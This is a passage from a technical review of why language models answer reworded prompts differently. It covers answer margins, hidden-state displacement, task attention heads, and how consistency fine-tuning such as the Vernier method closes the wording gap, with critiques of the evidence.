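A weak task signal matters most when another task competes with the intended one. One example prompt is "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, which is Dodge for this car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. But the Hwasong-6 is a missile, and "North Korea" could be its producer or its country. The model answered "America". The ambiguous prompts activated the heads for producers less and the heads for countries more than prompts with a clearer example, such as "Gmail: Google".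 Other failures did not require a competing task, and the model named the film instead.

Apple is not a country, so naming the producer is the only task that fits both examples. The prompt therefore still determines the task, and a weak signal is a reasonable explanation of the error. It is less clear that this explanation applies to a second experiment, where the model has to pick a number from a list. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 show that it should pick the even number, and the model was right 94% of the time. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, its accuracy was 0%. But these examples fit "pick the first number" equally well, so the prompt doesn't show which task is intended.

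The task heads explain only part of prompt sensitivity. Inserting their outputs recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, and 12% to 50% on tasks that combine two steps. The threshold for counting a head as a task head is also loose, since nine of its ten top tokens may be unrelated to the task. However, word lists written by three other language models yielded similar heads. Most of the heads that produce function vectors, another representation of the task, are not task heads.

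It is also unclear how much of this applies to the alarm question. Its two wordings pose the same comparison in almost the same words, so there is less reason to expect the task signal to differ.

### Answers that were close to begin with

If a model gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the next one, almost any change can change its answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measured the gap between the two most probable answers on French questions, then edited the text. In all six models, right answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest gap.

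Near-ties can flip even when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied a language model that judges other models' responses. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed 43.4% of its verdicts where the margin had been zero, but only about 5% at the two largest margins. Studies that sample their answers therefore need to rerun the original prompt before they attribute a flip to wording. Yu avoids sampling noise by reading the answer from the probabilities, but narrow margins are still a problem. Rewording moved Qwen2.5-7B's answer probability by 15.5 points on average, and a shift of that size against the chosen answer reverses any choice with a probability below 65.5%.

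Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, describe what such a disturbance does to the margin. They gave models an image with a yes-or-no question, then added an unrelated passage, mostly from Wikipedia. With m as log P(yes) − log P(no), the margins with and without the passage roughly followed a straight line:

m_with ≈ a × m_without + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects are in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and the line explained 90% of the variance. The new margin is zero when the old one is 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.91. The model therefore tends to switch from "yes" to "no" when it had given "yes" a probability below about 87%.

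Their explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1. If the passage takes a share 1 − λ of the attention, the image and the question keep λ, so the original margin shrinks to λ times its size and the passage adds its own contribution. This assumes that the passage leaves the attention scores of the other tokens about the same and that the later layers respond roughly linearly. The effect also depends on how the passage is introduced. On one benchmark, the passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but 42.0% when a sentence introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image.

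Shrinking alone would not change any answers, because multiplying a margin by 0.55 does not change its sign. The flips come from b and from the scatter around the line. Where the line fits well, this is a simple form of misalignment, the shifted case of the toy model, and adding 1.05 to every margin would restore nearly all the original answers.

Researchers could fit the same line to the margins of original and reworded prompts, using only the output probabilities. The shifted toy state gives a slope of 1 and a nonzero b, and the weakened state gives a slope between 0 and 1. The erased and rotated states both give a slope of 0, so distinguishing them still requires a new probe. A positive slope doesn't prove that the answer survived, because a model's biases towards "yes" or "no" on particular questions can also carry over.

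One result in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* doesn't fit the idea that the edits only shrank margins. When Qwen3-14B answered with 40–50% confidence, it was right 50.91% of the time on the original questions but only 33.58% on the heavily edited ones. If the edits had only shrunk the margins, this group would now include answers that used to be more confident, and its accuracy should have risen. The model had probably lost or misread some information about the right answer, though this result covers only one confidence range in one model.

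### Margin, displacement and growth

A narrow margin shows which questions are at risk, but not which rewording of a question will fail. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried to predict this from three quantities:

- the margin on the original prompt, meaning the score of the correct option minus the highest score among the others
- the displacement, meaning the distance between the two wordings' hidden states at the last token of a chosen layer
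- the growth, meaning how many times larger that distance is a few layers later

The experiment used 500 exam questions from MMLU, each with six kinds of rewriting, such as added distractions or sentences of the form "It was X that...". Qwen3-32B failed on 8.06% of the rewrites of questions it had originally answered correctly. A logistic regression on the three quantities ranked the failures above the successes with an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone. For Gemma 4 31B the figures were 0.910 and 0.787. Each test used questions and a kind of rewriting that the regression had not been fitted on, so the same relationship holds across quite different edits.

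All rewrites of a question share the same margin, so the margin can't explain differences between them. Across 625 pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68.0% of pairs and the larger growth in 77.8%.

The prediction transferred less well to ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. For Qwen, the margin alone had an AUC of 0.956, higher than the 0.926 for the three quantities together. The regression also predicted an average failure rate of 10.0%, but the actual rate was 2.5%. A version that used the later distance instead of the growth reached 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised it after seeing the first result.

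A good prediction also doesn't establish the cause. In an AI-assisted audit of 600 of the MMLU rewrites, three of the six kinds failed the check for preserving the task. The regression had an AUC of 0.953 on the rewrites that passed and 0.961 on those that failed, so it predicts about equally well whether or not the text may have lost information.

### Equal displacement, opposite effects

Hu and colleagues prove that displacement and growth can't determine the effect on the answer. Let δ_a be the difference between the two wordings' states at the earlier layer and δ_b the difference at the later one. Any δ_b can be split into a part along δ_a and a part r at right angles to it:

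δ_b = (1 + q)δ_a + r, so ‖δ_b‖² = (1 + q)²‖δ_a‖² + ‖r‖².

Replacing r with −r leaves the length of δ_b, and so the growth, exactly the same. But a linear read-out with weights g changes by

g·δ_b = (1 + q) g·δ_a + g·r,

and the last term changes sign. For example, let δ_a be (1, 0), let q be 0 and let r be either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The later difference is then (1, 1) or (1, −1), with a length of 1.41 in both cases. If the margin is the second coordinate and starts at 0.5, the first rewording raises it to 1.5 and the second lowers it to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong.

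They tested whether the direction of r matters in Qwen3-32B by swapping it between a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping q and the lengths fixed. The swap corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%) and made 15 of 44 right answers wrong (34%). Random directions of matched size corrected about 39% of failures and made about 1% of right answers wrong. Direction clearly matters, but many of the failures were evidently close enough to the boundary for a random push to correct them.

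### Repairs with the paired direction

Hu and colleagues then edited a smaller part of the model, the output of a single attention or feed-forward block at the last token. They added the difference between the original and reworded outputs, which they call the natural paired direction, to the reworded run. They first measured the average effect over all rewrites, most of which had not failed, and found no clear benefit for any of the three kinds of rewriting. A follow-up analysis suggested that this was because the edit helped when the rewording had lowered the margin and did harm when the rewording had raised it.

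They therefore selected a block by its effect on failures. They chose the attention output of layer 54 before testing it on 250 new ReClor questions. The paired direction repaired 13 of 27 failures, whereas 108 random draws of matched size repaired none. The average effect over all rewrites was again unclear. The 27 failures came from only 21 questions, and a language model had screened the rewrites.

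Because the paired direction comes from the original prompt's run, it could supply the answer, just as the donor could in Yu's patches. Hu and colleagues tested this by rotating the answer options through four orders. When they copied in attention output from a run of the original prompt with the options in a different order, the model chose the letter that had been correct in that order 24.8% of the time, versus 0.5% without the edit. This edit was about five times as large as the usual one, but the result shows that the attention output can carry an answer letter.

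But the letter doesn't explain most of the repairs. Across the four orders, the paired direction repaired 16 of 37 failures. Directions from other questions with the same correct letter, adjusted to the same size, repaired 10 of 148. Most of these other questions had not failed, so their directions may have contained little about the letter. The paired direction probably carries something specific to the question, but this still comes from the original prompt.

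Reordering the options also provides evidence without a donor. Hu and colleagues considered questions that the model answered correctly in all four orders under the original wording. Of the 32 rewrites of these questions that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, three in two, one in three and none in all four. If a rewording had removed the answer and the model guessed independently in each order, it would fail in exactly one order only about 5% of the time. If it always chose the same letter, it would fail in three. Most of these rewrites had therefore not lost the answer, since the model answered the same wording correctly in three of the four orders.

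We would expect this pattern if the margin were narrow, because the order of the options would then be enough to change the answer. The pattern would also fit a misalignment that appears only in some orders. Comparing the margins across the four orders would help distinguish these explanations, since a generally narrow margin should stay small in all of them, while an order-specific misalignment could turn a large margin into a confident error. Researchers could apply the same check to other multiple-choice benchmarks without examining the model's internals.

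### Do models scatter prompts with the same meaning?

Liu and Chu offer a more general account, in which models fail to bring prompts with the same meaning together. They start from a first-order Taylor expansion. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two wordings and π(y) is the probability of the correct answer, then

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

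‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If this bound were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give nearly the same probability. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ten kinds of picture. Its representations of pictures of the same kind moved closer together through the first three of its four stages, then apart in the last. The network was more accurate when these representations were closer in the third stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models, which lack this clustering, have to learn each wording separately.

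The distances are not directly comparable because only the ResNet vectors, not the language models' hidden states, were scaled to length 1 before measurement. Two vectors at an angle of 10° are 0.17 apart if both have length 1 and 17 apart if both have length 100, so the growing distance may partly reflect longer vectors. In Yu's models, the two wordings' final states still pointed in similar directions, although Yu tested a different kind of edit.

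Clustering also depends on how far apart prompts with different meanings are, but Liu and Chu measure only prompts with the same meaning. If different questions are 300 apart, wordings of one question that are 70 apart still form a cluster.

The answer may change little even when the bound is large, because the displacement may be at right angles to the gradient. In the first test by Hu and colleagues, restoring the block's original output reduced the later displacement by about 10% on average, with no clear benefit to the answers. In Gemma, they compared pairs of mirror-image edits and found that the edits that reduced the displacement more did not repair more answers.

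The Taylor expansion is also least reliable for large displacements. Hu and colleagues tried a similar first-order prediction halfway through Qwen3-32B, and its AUC was 0.683, well below that of the margin alone. First-order prediction works better near the output. At layer 54, the gradient's estimate of a patch's effect was off by 0.18 on average, compared with an average effect of 0.90.

Liu and Chu support their account with a correlation. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also changed their answers more often between prompts. But each family has only two or three models, and larger models may differ in other ways.

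They also find that the prompt template usually accounts for more of the variation in the answer's score than the question does. Some of this comes from the choice of templates. Several end right after the last option, without "Answer:" or a request for a letter, so a model is less likely to produce a letter next. Typos generally dispersed the states more than formatting changes and paraphrases did. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether reordering the template moves the states further than replacing words with synonyms.

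Liu and Chu already compute the quantities needed for a more direct test. The dot product of the displacement and the gradient, unlike the product of their lengths, gives the predicted change in the answer, including its sign. If this change is small, the dispersion has little first-order effect on the answer.

If the dispersion is large, new probes must still be trained on the reworded prompts to distinguish information loss from misalignment. It is information loss if the states for different answers overlap so much that the new probes fail, and misalignment if the new probes succeed where the old one fails.

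## Training the gap away and measuring again

If a small change to a model's weights makes it answer both wordings equally well, the resulting changes inside the model may show what was wrong. Yu tests this idea by training with a method called Vernier and then repeating the measurements of probe transfer, logit-lens disagreement and similarity.

Part of the method is consistency training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines this as any training that encourages similar outputs or internal states for related inputs, without needing labelled answers. The general loss is

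E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of prompt x, f is the thing that has to match, and d measures the mismatch. Vernier matches answer probabilities. But it also trains on the correct answers, so it can teach a model the task as well as make it consistent.

### One training step

Vernier freezes the original weights and trains a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Yu puts adapters on the attention projections in every layer and uses rank 16, so each addition can change that matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means training about 10 million parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model.

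Each step works as follows:

1. Run the model on both wordings of a batch of questions.
2. At the decision token, take the probabilities of the permitted answers, p₀ for the original prompt and p₁ for the reworded one.
3. Compute the loss, and change only the adapter to reduce it.

For a question with correct answer y, the loss is

L = α[−log p₀(y) − log p₁(y)] + (β/2)[KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)].

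The first bracket rewards correct answers to both wordings. The second uses the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Yu sets α and β to 1 and trains for 500 steps on 1,500 CLadder questions, so training goes through each pair about five times.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer to the alarm question a probability of 0.90 with the original wording and 0.60 with the new one. The answer terms add up to 0.62 and the KL term is 0.27. If the second probability rises to 0.90, the sum of the answer terms falls to 0.21 and the KL term falls to 0.

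Answers can still differ between wordings when the KL term is small. Yu proves that if the top answer to every original prompt leads by at least γ, and the KL term averages G, the share of answers that differ between the wordings is at most √(2G)/γ. With G = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, up to 28% could differ. Yu doesn't rely on this bound, because many answers are near-ties.

### What each explanation predicts

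If the reworded prompt had lost information, Yu expects training to close the gap by adding a shortcut, memorising a pattern of answers, suppressing information about the names or worsening performance on the original prompts. If the model had only misread the information, accuracy on reworded prompts should rise without falling on the originals. The hidden states for the two versions should also become more similar, their intermediate answers should converge, and the probe for the variable names should transfer better. Consistency training without placeholders should not have the same effect.

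### Accuracy after training

The table shows results on 200 questions from each benchmark, before and after training on CLadder alone. For all models except the 32B one, the results after training are averages over three runs.

| Model | CLadder, original | CLadder, reworded | CLadder gap | CRASS gap | e-CARE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.625 → 0.868 | 0.545 → 0.893 | 8.0 → −2.5 | 34.0 → 24.8 | 23.0 → 18.8 |
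| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 → 0.955 | 0.580 → 0.950 | 3.5 → 0.5 | 27.0 → 19.7 | 21.5 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.565 → 0.970 | 0.585 → 0.965 | −2.0 → 0.5 | 27.5 → 22.5 | 19.5 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.540 → 0.945 | 0.515 → 0.948 | 2.5 → −0.3 | 40.5 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 17.8 |

Training closes the gap on CLadder, but it also raises accuracy on the original prompts by 24 to 41 points. On a sample of 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 2.4 points before training, and training raised its accuracy by 28 points on the original prompts and 32 on the reworded ones. Both gains are more than ten times the size of the gap, so any change inside the model could come from the model learning to answer the questions better overall.

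Some of what the models learned must be specific to CLadder. After training, both the 7B and the 14B model answered all 57 reworded interventional questions correctly, compared with 94.7% of the originals. If some of these questions, like those about coffee and the sister, can't be answered from the information they give, a perfect score requires knowledge of how the benchmark works.

The transfer to CRASS is more interesting because the adapter never saw a CRASS question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on reworded CRASS prompts rose from 0.505 to 0.622, so these prompts must have contained some information that the model had not been using well. On all 274 questions, the gap fell from 35.0 to 23.7 points for the 7B model and from 27.4 to 16.8 for the 14B model. The transfer to e-CARE is weak. On 1,000 questions, the gap fell from 20.7 to 18.7 points for the 7B model and from 23.2 to 22.4 for the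 14B model. Rewording removes nouns that the answers may depend on in both benchmarks, so training on CLadder is unlikely to close their gaps completely.

Yu also trained the 7B and 14B models on all three benchmarks together, which reduced the CRASS gap to 5.5 points in both. Training can't have restored the deleted nouns, but the models may have learned what a correct option usually looks like. Because only 274 CRASS questions were available, the separation between training and test questions also matters a great deal.

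### Which part of the training matters?

The ablations for Qwen2.5-7B leave out or replace parts of the method. Each row is a single run, so Vernier's figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Training | CLadder, original | CLadder, reworded | CLadder gap | CRASS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.545 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Original prompts only | 0.850 | 0.755 | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| Dropout consistency | 0.965 | 0.780 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
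| Both wordings, no KL | 0.885 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| Both wordings, KL over all tokens | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| Vernier | 0.870 | 0.890 | −2.0 | 25.0 |

Dropout consistency, also called R-Drop, runs each original prompt through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and penalises differences between the two outputs. Like training on original prompts only, it never shows the model a placeholder.

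Yu concludes that training on pairs of wordings closes the gap and that the KL term adds little, which is right on CLadder. But training on the original prompts alone raised accuracy on the reworded ones by 21 points, from 0.545 to 0.755, and adding the second wording raised it by another 12 points. Most of the improvement on reworded prompts therefore came from learning the task.

Yu also takes the wider gap after training on original prompts as a sign that the model came to rely more on the names, but the gap could have widened without that. If the rewording still flipped 14% of answers, as it did before training, and did so at random, an accuracy of 0.85 would give a gap of 9.8 points, close to the 9.5 that Yu found. The same calculation gives 13.0 points after dropout consistency, where Yu found 18.5, so that gap is harder to explain this way.

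The CRASS results are a bigger problem for Yu's argument, which relies on transfer to other benchmarks. Dropout consistency, which uses no placeholders, reduced the CRASS gap to 25.5 points, almost the same as Vernier's 25.0. Much of this transfer evidently doesn't require matched wordings. The samples are too small to rank methods this close, since the 95% interval for Vernier's 9-point reduction runs from 3.0 to 15.5. Yu's comparison on all 274 questions includes only the two versions trained on both wordings. The version without the KL term did better, with a gap of 18.2 points compared with 23.4. Adding the dropout run to that comparison would be an easy way to test whether the placeholders matter.

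### Inside the retrained models

These measurements come from the final layer on the 200 CLadder questions.

| Model | Probe transfer | Disagreement | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.480 → 0.695 | 0.155 → 0.028 | 0.963 → 0.995 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.590 → 0.680 | 0.173 → 0.035 | 0.979 → 0.995 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.585 → 0.705 | 0.136 → 0.044 | 0.960 → 0.992 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.615 → 0.655 | 0.044 → 0.044 | 0.990 → 0.990 |

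Without the KL term, Qwen2.5-7B's probe transfer still reached 0.690, but its disagreement fell only to 0.074. Yu infers that training on both wordings aligns the representations and that the KL term mainly brings the answer probabilities closer together.

The fall in disagreement is weak evidence about the original fault, because the KL term directly penalises what final-layer disagreement measures. Even without that term, the training would reduce disagreement by pushing the probability of the correct answer towards 1 for both wordings. The result shows that the training generalised to new CLadder questions, but a model that had learned a shortcut for both wordings would show the same fall in disagreement.

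The rise in probe transfer is less obviously a product of the training loss, which has no term for names. Yu sees it as evidence against information loss, since the model did not close the gap by discarding the story. That argues against a shortcut that ignores the story, but the model could also use one that depends on recognising it. CLadder reuses its stories, and the training pairs show the model both "ringing alarm" and "ringing X3". A model could learn from these pairs that "ringing" goes with the alarm story, and then learn which answers are common for that story. The names would become easier to decode because the model had learned to infer them from the remaining words.

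The two states also became more similar, and a probe gives similar answers to similar states. The probe's transfer could therefore rise just because its accuracy on the reworded prompts moved closer to its accuracy on the originals. Without its accuracy on the originals before and after training, we can't tell whether the final state holds more information about the story or holds the same information more consistently across wordings.

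The best reason for doubt is that the same changes occur in models with no gap to repair. Qwen2.5-3B had a gap of 0.5 points both before and after training, yet its probe transfer rose by 0.29, more than in any other model, and its disagreement halved. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better on the reworded prompts before training, and it also shows all the same changes. This training therefore produces these internal changes whether or not the model was misreading the placeholders.

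### Where the training fails

Training closed Phi-3-mini's 4.5-point gap, mostly by lowering accuracy on the original prompts from 0.585 to 0.550. Accuracy on the reworded prompts rose from 0.540 to 0.550. Yu counts this as evidence against misalignment. But the standard learning rate had made the model give the same answer every time, so Yu used a rate 20 times lower and stopped after 70 steps. The similarity and disagreement didn't change, which suggests that the model had hardly learned anything, so the result provides little evidence about what caused the gap. Moving the adapter from the attention layers to the feed-forward layers didn't help either, and by step 100 accuracy on both wordings had fallen to 0.490.

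Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap went from −9.0 to 3.5 points, and its probe transfer fell by 0.09. Yu takes the contrast with the 3B model as a sign that the method only works in models with enough capacity. Gemma-2-2B improved on both wordings and its gap went from 9.5 to −2.0 points, but its disagreement more than doubled. This can happen if a model starts with probabilities near 50–50, where there is little room for disagreement, and then becomes more confident. Gemma also shows that the gap can close without the internal changes that Yu treats as the sign of realignment.

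In Mistral-7B, the standard training raised CLadder accuracy to 0.980 and 0.995, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. With the lower learning rate, GSM8K accuracy fell to 45.5%, and the model no longer improved on the original CLadder prompts. For that run, Yu chose the checkpoint at step 150, where the gap was 0.5 points; 25 steps later it was −4.0. Because Yu selected the checkpoint by its gap on the same 200 questions, the near-zero gap is not an independent result.

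The 14B model also failed on a placeholder style it had not seen in training, VAR_A and VAR_B. Its gap grew from 8.5 to 14.5 points, although its accuracy on those prompts rose from 0.530 to 0.775. The 7B model had no gap on the same style after training. At least in the 14B model, part of the repair was specific to X1 and X2.

### Uncovering an ability or teaching it

Yu acknowledges that closing the gap doesn't prove that a model has learned a causal method, and that training may have changed how later layers use the hidden state. Yu also notes that the tests of general ability can detect only large damage. Yu therefore concludes only that, in the models where the method works, replacing the names had not simply erased the relevant content.

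Even this does not follow from the measurements after training. In the toy model, suppose the reworded state was noise. The percentages are still in the prompt, so an adapter in the lower layers could learn to compute the answer from them and write (2y, 0) at the decision token. If the state was instead rotated to (0, 2y), the adapter could learn to rotate it back to (2y, 0). The two repaired models would have the same state, accuracy and probe results, although before training the answer was missing from one model's state and only rotated in the other's.

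How much training a repair needs is a better clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy can't distinguish fine-tuning that brings out a latent ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They propose measuring how much predictive information the model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test.

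Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 1 bit per answer and ends at 0.4. If the loss drops to 0.4 after 10 examples, the excess description length is about 6 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,500 examples, the excess is about 450 bits.

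*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it studies. Compared with these figures, Vernier's update, which used 10 million parameters and 1,500 labelled questions, is not small.

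Measuring the wording gap requires separating how well the model learns the task from how well it handles the wording. A researcher could first train the model on original prompts until accuracy levels off, then count how many reworded examples it takes to close the remaining gap. For Qwen2.5-7B, this second stage would start with accuracies near 0.850 and 0.755. If ten examples closed the gap, and the improvement carried over to other placeholder styles, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

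### Matching outputs or hidden states

Other researchers have compared consistency training on outputs with consistency training on hidden states, mostly for misleading hints rather than rewordings. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer. The output method trains the model to give the same response with the hint as it gave without it. The hidden-state method minimises the squared distance between the states for the prompts with and without the hint, at every layer and every token after the hint.

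The two methods worked about equally well against such hints. But in Gemma 3 4B, matching the outputs moved the hidden states further apart, while matching the hidden states barely reduced the output loss. Two training losses can therefore reduce the same fault while changing the hidden states in opposite directions. Vernier also matches outputs, but its hidden states became more similar, so output matching has no fixed effect on similarity.

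*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the average shift that each kind of training causes in a model's internal activity. In Gemma-3-4B, three methods that match internal states or attention patterns caused similar shifts. Output matching caused a shift unrelated to those three in the attention and feed-forward outputs, and partly opposite to them in deeper layers. To exclude changes that any fine-tuning would cause, Gautam and colleagues compared these shifts with those from ordinary instruction training, a comparison missing from Yu's internal measurements.

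The most detailed study of what remains after a repair is Gupta, Zhang and Jin's *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods on the same data. They already knew which attention heads in these models carry a hint to the answer. After training, the models followed the trained hint much less. Patching in those heads' activations from a prompt without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads, so the training had left the original mechanism in use.

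They then copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For the methods that match hidden states or attention, copying either of the two blocks before the hint-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers. Copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. So the training mostly reduced the hint's effect before it reached those heads. Vernier's adapter also covers every layer, so it could compensate for a misreading early on without changing the part that misreads. The comparison is limited because a hint adds misleading text, while a placeholder removes a familiar word.

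Gupta and colleagues also tested how much of output matching's effect comes from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, without any hints in the prompts. On Gemma, this alone achieved two thirds of the reduction in hint-following for the trained hint, but on Llama it made the model follow hints more.

For actual rewordings, *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) averages the middle-layer states over all tokens and matches the averages for clean and altered instructions. Averaging may hide most of the difference. Yu found that training Qwen2.5-7B raised the similarity of the averaged states by only 0.006, compared with 0.032 at the decision token.

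In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) match outputs without using correct answers. They take the model's majority answer across 4 to 15 prompt formats and train the model towards that answer in the other formats. Over 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.62% and the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.94%. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the F1 score rose in 74 of 80 cases. Since the training supplied no correct answers, these gains are better evidence than Vernier's that the model could already do the tasks. But the gains may come largely from learning to use the answer format, and they don't show what any particular hidden state contained.

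### Controls for a repair

The easiest control would use adapters that Yu has already trained. If the adapters trained only on original prompts and those trained with dropout consistency also show a large rise in probe transfer, the rise comes from learning CLadder and not from aligning the wordings. Training a similar adapter on an unrelated task would show how much of the rise comes from fine-tuning in general.

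A second control would replace the correct answers with the model's own answers to the original prompts, as Irpan and colleagues do. Training could then make the model's answers to reworded prompts match its original ones while teaching it much less about the task. The result would be much easier to interpret if accuracy on the original prompts stayed near 0.625 and accuracy on new reworded prompts rose to that level. Researchers should also let the model write out its answer. Yu's tests read the answer from the first token, but Gupta and colleagues found that answers read this way differed from written ones on up to a fifth of prompts.

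Updating only the last layers would test the misalignment explanation most directly. The frozen lower layers would produce the same hidden states for a reworded prompt as they did in the original model, so if the update closed the gap on new questions and new stories, those states must have contained the information needed. Li and colleagues came close to this test when they retrained only the final projection and recovered much of the accuracy on science questions. Irpan and colleagues tried a weaker version for misleading hints in Gemma 2 2B. The model avoided the suggested answer 60.0% of the time when they updated only the second half of the layers, compared with 64.0% when they updated all of them.

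The last layers can learn shortcuts too, so this test should start from a model that has already learned the task on original prompts. Success would also not prove that the last layers caused the error. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argued that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was the necessary or best place to intervene. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by training small edits at 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. The edits worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did edits at 16 random heads. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough alone, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.
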